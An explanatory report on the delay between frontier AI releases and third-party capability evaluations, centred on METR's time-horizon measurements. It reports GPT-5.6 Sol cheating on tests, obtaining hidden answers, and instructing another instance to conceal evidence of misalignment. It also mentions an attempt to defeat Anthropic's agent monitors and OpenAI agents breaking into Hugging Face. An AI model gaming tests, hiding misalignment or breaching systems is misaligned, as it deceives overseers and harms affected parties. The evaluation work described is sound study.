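# The delay between frontier AI model releases and third-party capability evaluations

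## What do third-party evaluators do, and which delays are being measured?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Developers test their models and report the tests in a system card, a document usually published on the day of release. A handful of outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run their own tests. Their results often come out after the public has begun to use the model, and some models never receive an outside test.

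Many developers have promised to match their safeguards to what a model can do, and governments use third-party tests to learn what new systems might help malicious users do. If a test result is late, both have to make decisions without it. The length of the delay depends on which two dates are compared, and developers and evaluators publish only some of those dates.

### Capabilities, safeguards and checkpoints

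A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it has help to perform at its best. Evaluators try different prompts and settings, and they usually place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through a task. This search is called elicitation, and it has no natural end point. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the best performance a well-motivated user might get from a model.

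Safeguard tests, unlike capability tests, measure how well refusal training, filters and similar measures stop users from drawing on a dangerous capability. If a model declines to help someone break into a server, the safeguard has worked, but the tester hasn't learned whether the model could have helped. For this reason, AISI treats safeguards as a separate test area, and its capability testers may have to get past them first. Some developers instead give evaluators a version of the model without refusals.

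An evaluator who has to wait for the release usually gets only the commercial version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. Either problem can lead to a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

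Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at many points in its training, and the checkpoint that outside evaluators test may differ from the one the public later gets. Models also change after release. AISI lists web search, longer inputs and customer fine-tuning (additional training on a narrow set of examples) among the changes that could justify a new test.

### The evaluators and their access

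METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. It mainly tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR began in 2023 as an offshoot of another AI safety nonprofit. Its funding is mainly philanthropic, and it accepts free computing credits, but no payment, from the major AI companies whose models it helps to test.

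AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a wider remit. It examines whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology or carry out cyberattacks, how far models can act without human oversight, and how they affect individuals and society. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Department of Commerce and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI focuses on capabilities relevant to national security, such as cyberattack and biology. Its predecessor signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

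Two private organisations have narrower specialities. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or users in pursuit of a hidden goal, which involves testing what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, tests whether models give practical help with dangerous biology, for instance by solving problems that arise in a virology laboratory.

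These bodies can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), rules on independent audits are emerging in US states, Congress and agreements with the White House, but access for organisations like METR still depended on company policy as of November 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues object that it does not specify what that means in practice.

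Developers give evaluators varying levels of access. Most evaluators get black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but not inspect its internal workings. The most extensive access comes in embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company much as employees do. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff this kind of access. Once a model is public, evaluators no longer need the developer to grant them access, though some practical hurdles remain. To test an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

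### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the figure that people outside the field quote most. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They ran every model on a task suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours.

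To estimate GPT-5's time horizon, METR plots the model's success rate on each task against the time the task takes a human. The success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the points, using the logarithm of the human time, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

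The predicted success rate is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with GPT-5's horizon should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes and on 20% of tasks that take a little over eleven hours.

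These figures are averages over dissimilar tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Some estimates changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. This is probably why Lee (2026) puts GPT-5 at three hours in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee explains that the strongest models are the hardest to measure because METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it cannot, and by early 2026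 it had too few that the strongest models could not solve. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published new capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

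METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to produce one of these numbers. Its staff first set up access and study how the model behaves, then choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small practice set of tasks. Next they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but staff have to restart when equipment breaks or tasks need repair. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, cases in which the model got its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. The Decoder reported that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted the cheating, and that METR trusted none of the values.

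### Five dates and the delays between them

Five dates in a model's life matter for the delay:

1. first internal use, when the developer's own staff start to work with the model;
2. first outside access, when an evaluator can start to test it or one of its checkpoints;
3. public release;
4. end of testing, when the evaluator has finished its runs and checks;
5. publication of the result.

The pre-release window is the time from the second date to the third. It limits what an evaluator can find out before the public gets the model, and in practice it has sometimes been less than a week. The publication lag is the time from the third date to the fifth. Together they cover the period from first access to published result. If the evaluator's work takes a fixed number of weeks, each week added to the window shortens the lag by a week, until the lag reaches zero. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini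 on 16 April 2025, and METR dates its results for both to the same day, which gives a lag of zero.

Release and publication are public events, so anyone can calculate a publication lag. The other three dates become public only if the developer or the evaluator discloses them. Each lag applies to one model and one evaluator, since AISI may have published on a model when METR has not. The lag measures how long the public waits, but AISI gives developers feedback on their systems, so a company may know a result well before its customers do.

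The first date matters because a model can have large effects before anyone outside the company can buy it. METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They were studying the pace of the company's research, not grading a single product, but their evidence included results from models that the public did not have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models behind the speed-up that METR described. Training of the first had ended in July, so more than three months had passed without a release when the report came out. Neither the window nor the lag has a length yet for such a model, although the company's staff are already using it. A prompt report can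 also leave much out. Infobae writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

An evaluator with early access to a model can still publish its result weeks after the model is announced. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April, and METR published its result on 8 May. If the tests ended in March, more than five weeks passed between the end of testing (the fourth date) and publication (the fifth).

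METR's policy accounts for part of that interval, since it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. The second condition may explain the rest. The estimate was "at least" 16 hours, at the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, and METR added the warning about measurements above 16 hours to its page on the same day as the estimate. The entry reads "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which suggests that METR tested an early checkpoint, in which case the figure might not hold exactly for the model Anthropic announced.

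A model that an evaluator never tests has no fourth or fifth date. METR says it skips some releases, and its page names a few recent ones without giving a time horizon. Outsiders can't distinguish such a model from one still being tested. Sixty days after release, they know only that the lag is at least sixty days. An average based only on published results omits these cases and so understates the typical delay.

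## Why do some models have no METR result?

In mid-August 2026, METR's page listed three recent models without a time horizon: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and xAI's Grok 4.3. The list was the same on 2 September. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's larger update on public models, so some of these models may now have time horizons.

The list covers only "some" of the models without a horizon. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got no figure that it trusted, but the model is not in this list or in the page's log of additions. As of 2 September, the latest entry in that log was Claude Mythos Preview, added almost four months earlier on 8 May. METR tells readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models and says it cannot promise to cover every notable release.

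METR's rule for every model is to publish a result once the model is public and METR trusts its estimate. A public model can therefore lack a result because METR never started a test, hasn't finished one, or finished one but didn't trust the estimate. Refused access is an unlikely reason for the three models on the list, because they were already public and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR access and tokens (the units developers use to measure how much a model is used).

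### Which models METR chooses to test

METR gives priority to evaluations that feed into an assessment of risks from autonomous AI. It sometimes also tests a model to answer a research question, or out of curiosity. Much of its work on risk adds no point to the time-horizon chart. Between March and August 2026, METR published:

- a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (12 March);
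- an attempt to defeat the systems with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents (26 March);
- a review of Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research (8 May);
- a Frontier Risk Report for February and March (19 May);
- an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (26 August).

Infobae reported that METR also had researchers working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is a lot of work for an organisation of about 30 people. METR has not said that any of this work took the place of a time-horizon measurement, but it overlapped with the months in which METR added no models to its time-horizon page.

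METR has also left out models it had measured before. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available to the public. The oldest would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others were so far behind the best models when they were released that a new estimate was unlikely to change the trend. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models with estimates only on the old suite.

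A model that was far behind at its release may lack a new figure, but a missing result doesn't by itself show that a model is weak. GPT-5.5 has no result, although METR added its predecessor, GPT-5.4, to its page in April and tested its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. That gap isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4. A missing result isn't a sign of unusual strength either. METR was late to test the June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured a horizon of 39 minutes, against about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. A forum commenter, tdko, had expected a longer horizon from a model that seemed so good in other respects.

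METR may not test a model simply because its capacity is limited, so a missing result isn't evidence of safety either. Even a low time horizon would be weak reassurance, because METR's tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model could do poorly on these and still give useful help with dangerous biology.

METR's list of unmeasured models helps prevent a misreading of its chart. Investors and AI researchers study the chart for signs that progress is slowing, according to The Indian Express, and AI companies compete for the highest score. The chart doesn't show when a model is missing. If METR adds nothing for four months, the highest point stays where it is, and a casual reader may think that the technology has stalled. The list shows that newer models exist and that only the measurements have stopped.

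METR withholds figures it doesn't trust, and the strongest models are the hardest to measure. Among the models METR has tested, very capable ones are therefore more likely to be missing from the chart than mediocre ones. The list can't correct for this bias, and anyone who treats the chart's highest point as the best that current AI can do will tend to underestimate it.

### From first access to a published figure

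METR starts its work on a model by arranging access to it. For an unreleased model, staff set up controls over who can use it and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways.

Staff can choose among several scaffolds for elicitation. One is ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. Others are Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff adjust the scaffold on separate practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability, because tuning it on the test tasks would inflate the model's score.

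The setup can affect the result. In January, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to AISI's Inspect, and compared five models on the same tasks in both. The horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and from 9.2 minutes to 6 for GPT-4o, but rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. However, the differences were small compared with the confidence intervals, and o3 had almost the same horizon in both systems on the enlarged task suite.

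Each run in the main test has a limit on tokens and time. METR reports about 1,000 runs, although six runs on each of the 228 tasks would make 1,368. The runs should take a day but take longer, partly because some tasks are faulty. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, which together made up two-fifths of the suite. These tasks usually had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

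After the runs finish, staff check whether the model had enough tokens, because running out may have caused it to fail. They use language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and flag further runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores before the results go into the software that fits the curve.

Mistakes can get past all of these checks. In March 2026, METR (2026) described an error in its use of regularisation, a technique that limits how closely a fitted curve follows its data. Correcting the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

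METR says it is working to speed up the process. A delay of one to two weeks is enough to push a result past a model's release date, but it can't explain why a result is still missing months later. GPT-5.5 was already out when METR evaluated the model's successor in June, yet it still had no time horizon on 2 September. METR had probably either decided not to test GPT-5.5 or failed to get an estimate it was willing to defend.

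### What runs, human times and new tasks cost

METR gives no prices in its account of the procedure, but the number of hours and tasks suggests that the main burden is labor. Computing is probably not the main obstacle, since AI companies supply much of what METR uses. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided access and tokens.

Human working time is harder to obtain. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so failed attempts add to the cost without counting toward the average. Of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more in January, it had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

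Timing three people on each of those 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours, even if nobody failed and no task took longer than eight hours. That is about a quarter of the 2,529 hours that professionals spent on all attempts in Kwa and colleagues' original study.

METR avoids this effort by estimating human times, which is less precise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. If this is right, inaccurate human times affect a single model's horizon much more than the trend,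 and people are waiting for that model's horizon after a release. The analysis is by a pseudonymous forum author who had AI write practically all of the code, but the code is public and others can check it.

Developing new tasks takes longest of all. The 73 tasks that METR added in January came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original study. The far longer tasks of the November update followed about ten months later. METR can't yet leave this work to AI. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America.

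That exercise also takes a lot of staff time to run, because an expert has to read each attempt at open-ended work such as designing an evaluation. Software can score the tasks in METR's original suite, which makes 1,000 runs feasible. METR has good reason to include open-ended tasks, because it found in earlier work that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. But each one it adds increases the staff hours needed to evaluate every future model.

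### The ceiling of the task suite

Even a careful evaluation can't produce a reliable figure if the model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, by The Decoder's count.

Five 16-hour tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 32-hour horizon. If the success curve is as steep as Kwa and colleagues' results imply, the first model should solve 50% of such tasks and the second about 64%. On five tasks, that is an average of 2.5 successes against 3.2, a difference that chance can easily produce.

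On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so METR would have learned little more by running each task 60 times instead of six. METR needs more long tasks to narrow the estimate.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, though METR still called the intervals very wide. In February it added Claude Opus 4.6, for which Lee reported an upper end 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite.

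Adding tasks also changes what the suite measures. In January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR can't measure past its longest tasks by extrapolating freely from short ones, because human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.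 Outside that range, the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which supports its method at the task lengths that matter now. But no one can tell from the existing tasks whether the line stays straight beyond the longest of them.

METR reached the limit in May, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the alarm was unwarranted. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he accepted that the model could probably solve METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, but argued that plenty of room remained at 80% and even more at 95%.

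He has a point about the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes. It is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, well within the suite's range. But using the 80% horizon would help only temporarily. It would reach 16 hours after a little more than two doublings, which would take about nine months at one doubling every four months.

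METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizon also still matters for judging danger, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable model.

METR's November update appears to have raised the limit on the task lengths it can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time for task length at 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, METR gains less than four months each time it doubles the length of its longest tasks.

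Measuring human times will also become slower as tasks get longer. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from one week to 3.6 months of full-time work in a little over a year. Timing one person on such a task would then take as long as the next doubling. METR would have to rely on estimates even more than it does now, which supports the claim in Kinniment and colleagues' title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

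### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had difficulty evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, mainly because the model cheated (METR, 2026). METR had more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR ran its usual suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

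METR counts both strategies that a task forbids and exploits of the test environment as cheating. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the expected answers that METR had hidden. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each treating such runs differently and relying on an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied assumption |
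|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved these tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well here as on similar tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have solved these tasks honestly |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this would have put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. The resulting figure may be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. The highest figure, equal to nearly seven working weeks, counts tasks as completed even though the model never did the work.

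Discarding the runs left METR without any data for several of the long tasks from which it learns most, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. The 71-hour estimate could also be too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve, because the remaining runs would then be on tasks that were easier for it.

METR trusted none of these figures but published them with a judgement about the model. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also believed that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

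A model without a reliable time-horizon estimate can still have an outside assessment, but one based on weaker evidence. METR relied on the long-term trend, which is a poor guide to a model that departs from it, and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions and that it can freely publish anything based only on public information. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential material. A developer could therefore keep such conclusions from the public, but it could hardly stop METR from publishing a time horizon measured on the released model.

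### Why more staff would not be enough

With more staff, METR could test some of the models it now skips and finish each evaluation sooner. But more reviewers would have helped little with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's existing staff had found enough cheating to know that the figures were unreliable. They lacked attempts at the same tasks without cheating, and a reviewer cannot tell from a run in which the model cheated how it would have done otherwise.

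METR could repeat the tests with stricter instructions, since it believes that scaffold prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. But the horizon would then depend partly on how well the instructions worked, and would be harder to compare with earlier models' horizons. Staff could also fix the tasks that the model exploited, but a stronger model may find flaws that nobody has noticed. Writing better and longer tasks is a more lasting solution. More staff could help with this, but probably not in the few weeks when a result for a new model is most useful.

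The difficulty grows when models detect that they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that works out how software will score its answer can aim for the score and neglect the task. In principle, it could also underperform deliberately, so a failure would no longer show that it couldn't do the task. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol did this. A time horizon is meaningful only if the model performs as well as it can and follows the rules, and METR finds it harder to be sure of either when the model can detect the test.

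METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment (aims at odds with the developer's). If later models showed far less cheating and other misbehavior, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check this, however many people took part, because the evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

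## How does the pace of evaluation compare with the pace of releases?

METR keeps a log of when it added models to its time-horizon page. The number of days between a model's release and its log entry is an estimate of the publication lag. The table lists this estimate for 18 models, with most release dates taken from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Added to METR's log | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
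| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | about 0 |
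| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
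| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median lag is 14 days, and lags range from zero to 77 days. The table omits two log entries. One covers DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models, but METR does not name the versions. The other is Claude Mythos Preview, which had no public release to count from. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, when partner companies were already using it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

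### How far to trust the log dates

METR launched the page on 6 February 2026, so it must have compiled the earlier entries from older records, and their dates are not exact. The GPT-5 entry is dated a day before OpenAI released the model, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the release date, 7 August, for METR's report on GPT-5.

The one-day lags for Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also be misleading, since an evaluation normally takes METR at least one to two weeks. Either METR had these models before their release, or it published the figures later than the dates inferred from the log. If all three lags were actually more than five weeks, the median for the whole table would rise from 14 days to about 30.

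Other log dates are later than METR's first announcement. METR published a report on DeepSeek-V3 on 12 February 2025 but didn't add the model to the log until 27 June, 135 days later. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has two entries, one from its release day and another from 3 February 2026, soon after METR enlarged its task suite. Using the second entry would give a lag of 76 days instead of zero.

Gemini 3 Pro first appears in that February entry, and GPT-5.2 follows a day later. METR may have waited for the new suite before measuring these models, which would partly explain their long lags. The log is also missing entries for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for which METR has published horizons of 86 and 75 minutes.

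### Testing before release and after

Seven of the 18 models have a lag of a day or less, and METR had worked on at least five of them before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as "pre-deployment", and METR (2025) describes the work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same way. METR also contributed to OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b. It published on o3 and o4-mini on their release day, so it almost certainly tested them earlier.

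The other 11 models have a median lag of 36 days, and the shortest lag among them is 11 days. When an evaluator has early access, the lag can be negative. METR published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR's latest evaluation report, on Claude Opus 5.5, is dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model.

Working with the developer doesn't guarantee a prompt result. METR lists its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a partnership with Anthropic, and it published the result 39 days after the model's release. Its 2024 partnership reports on GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 86 and 132 days, so long delays predate the frequent releases of 2026.

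After its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed no other single-model evaluation report for seven months, until the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table includes six models released in that time. Their time horizons were published at least 15 days after release, with a median lag of about 30 days.

METR has not said whether developers offered it less early access in those months. It may have preferred to spend its time on other work. It spent part of the period on the Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging misalignment risk than assessing a single model at its release.

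### Models still waiting for a figure

The table leaves out the three recent models that METR listed without a time horizon. As of 2 September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had been out for 139 days and GPT-5.5 for 132, and Grok 4.3 had been available as a beta for 138.

Adding these three models to the 18 in the table raises the median only from 14 days to 15. It would stay at 15 even if the three never got a result, because a median depends on how many models waited longer than the middle one, not how much longer they waited. So for most of 2026, the median would have looked reassuring while METR's page fell further behind. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* still reproduced a METR chart that ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added in May.

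METR did test GPT-5.5 in a different experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. This is useful evidence about GPT-5.5, but it covers a single research problem and can't be placed on the time-horizon chart.

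### How long a model stays in front

Whether a lag of several weeks matters depends partly on how soon a better model replaces the one being tested. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model kept the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models have held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

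Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. It notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant differences.

The median lag of 14 days is well under seven weeks, but it includes small and open-weight models that never led the field and excludes leading models that METR never measured. The models that set records on the index give a better comparison.

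From August 2025 to June 2026, 12 models set a record, and six of them appear in METR's log:

- in the log: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4;
- not in the log: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

The number of record-setters depends partly on which version of Epoch's scores is used. The count includes Claude Fable 5 because Epoch ranked it first in June with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch regularly recalculates all scores together, and a later version puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.29 points, which gives only 11 record-setters.

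Four of the missing models are OpenAI's "Pro" variants, which use more computing power on each answer. METR can reasonably give them low priority when it has tested the standard version. Without the Pro variants, the log covers six of eight models, missing only GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Coverage is lower if we count only the highest-scoring model from each release day. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as the slightly stronger GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 together with their Pro variants. That leaves eight record-setters, of which METR's log includes three: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex.

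The median delay for the eight record-setters that aren't Pro variants is about 45 days, almost as long as a typical model stays in the lead. This includes two models that had gone at least 85 and 132 days without a result by 2 September. Their final delays won't change the median, because both have already exceeded the delays of the other six.

GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, and METR published its figure for Gemini 3 Pro 54 days after that. METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, one day before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It published figures for those two models 13 days before GPT-5.4 was released.

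Between 18 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, METR's page had a figure for the strongest public model on 27 of 203 days. The count excludes Pro variants and treats the 0.09-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as a tie. During the previous 103 days, GPT-5 was the strongest model by the same measure, and METR, which had tested it before release, had a figure for it every day.

Anyone who checked METR's page to see what the best available model could do would usually have found a figure for an older one. A result for a model that has just been surpassed still has some value, because people go on using the model and its successor may be only slightly better.

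### How a backlog forms

Evaluators fall behind when new models arrive faster than staff can test them. Suppose developers release r models a month, each evaluation takes w team-weeks (weeks of work by one team), and the evaluator has C team-weeks available each month. The evaluator can then test C / w models a month. If r is greater than C / w, the backlog grows by r − C / w models a month.

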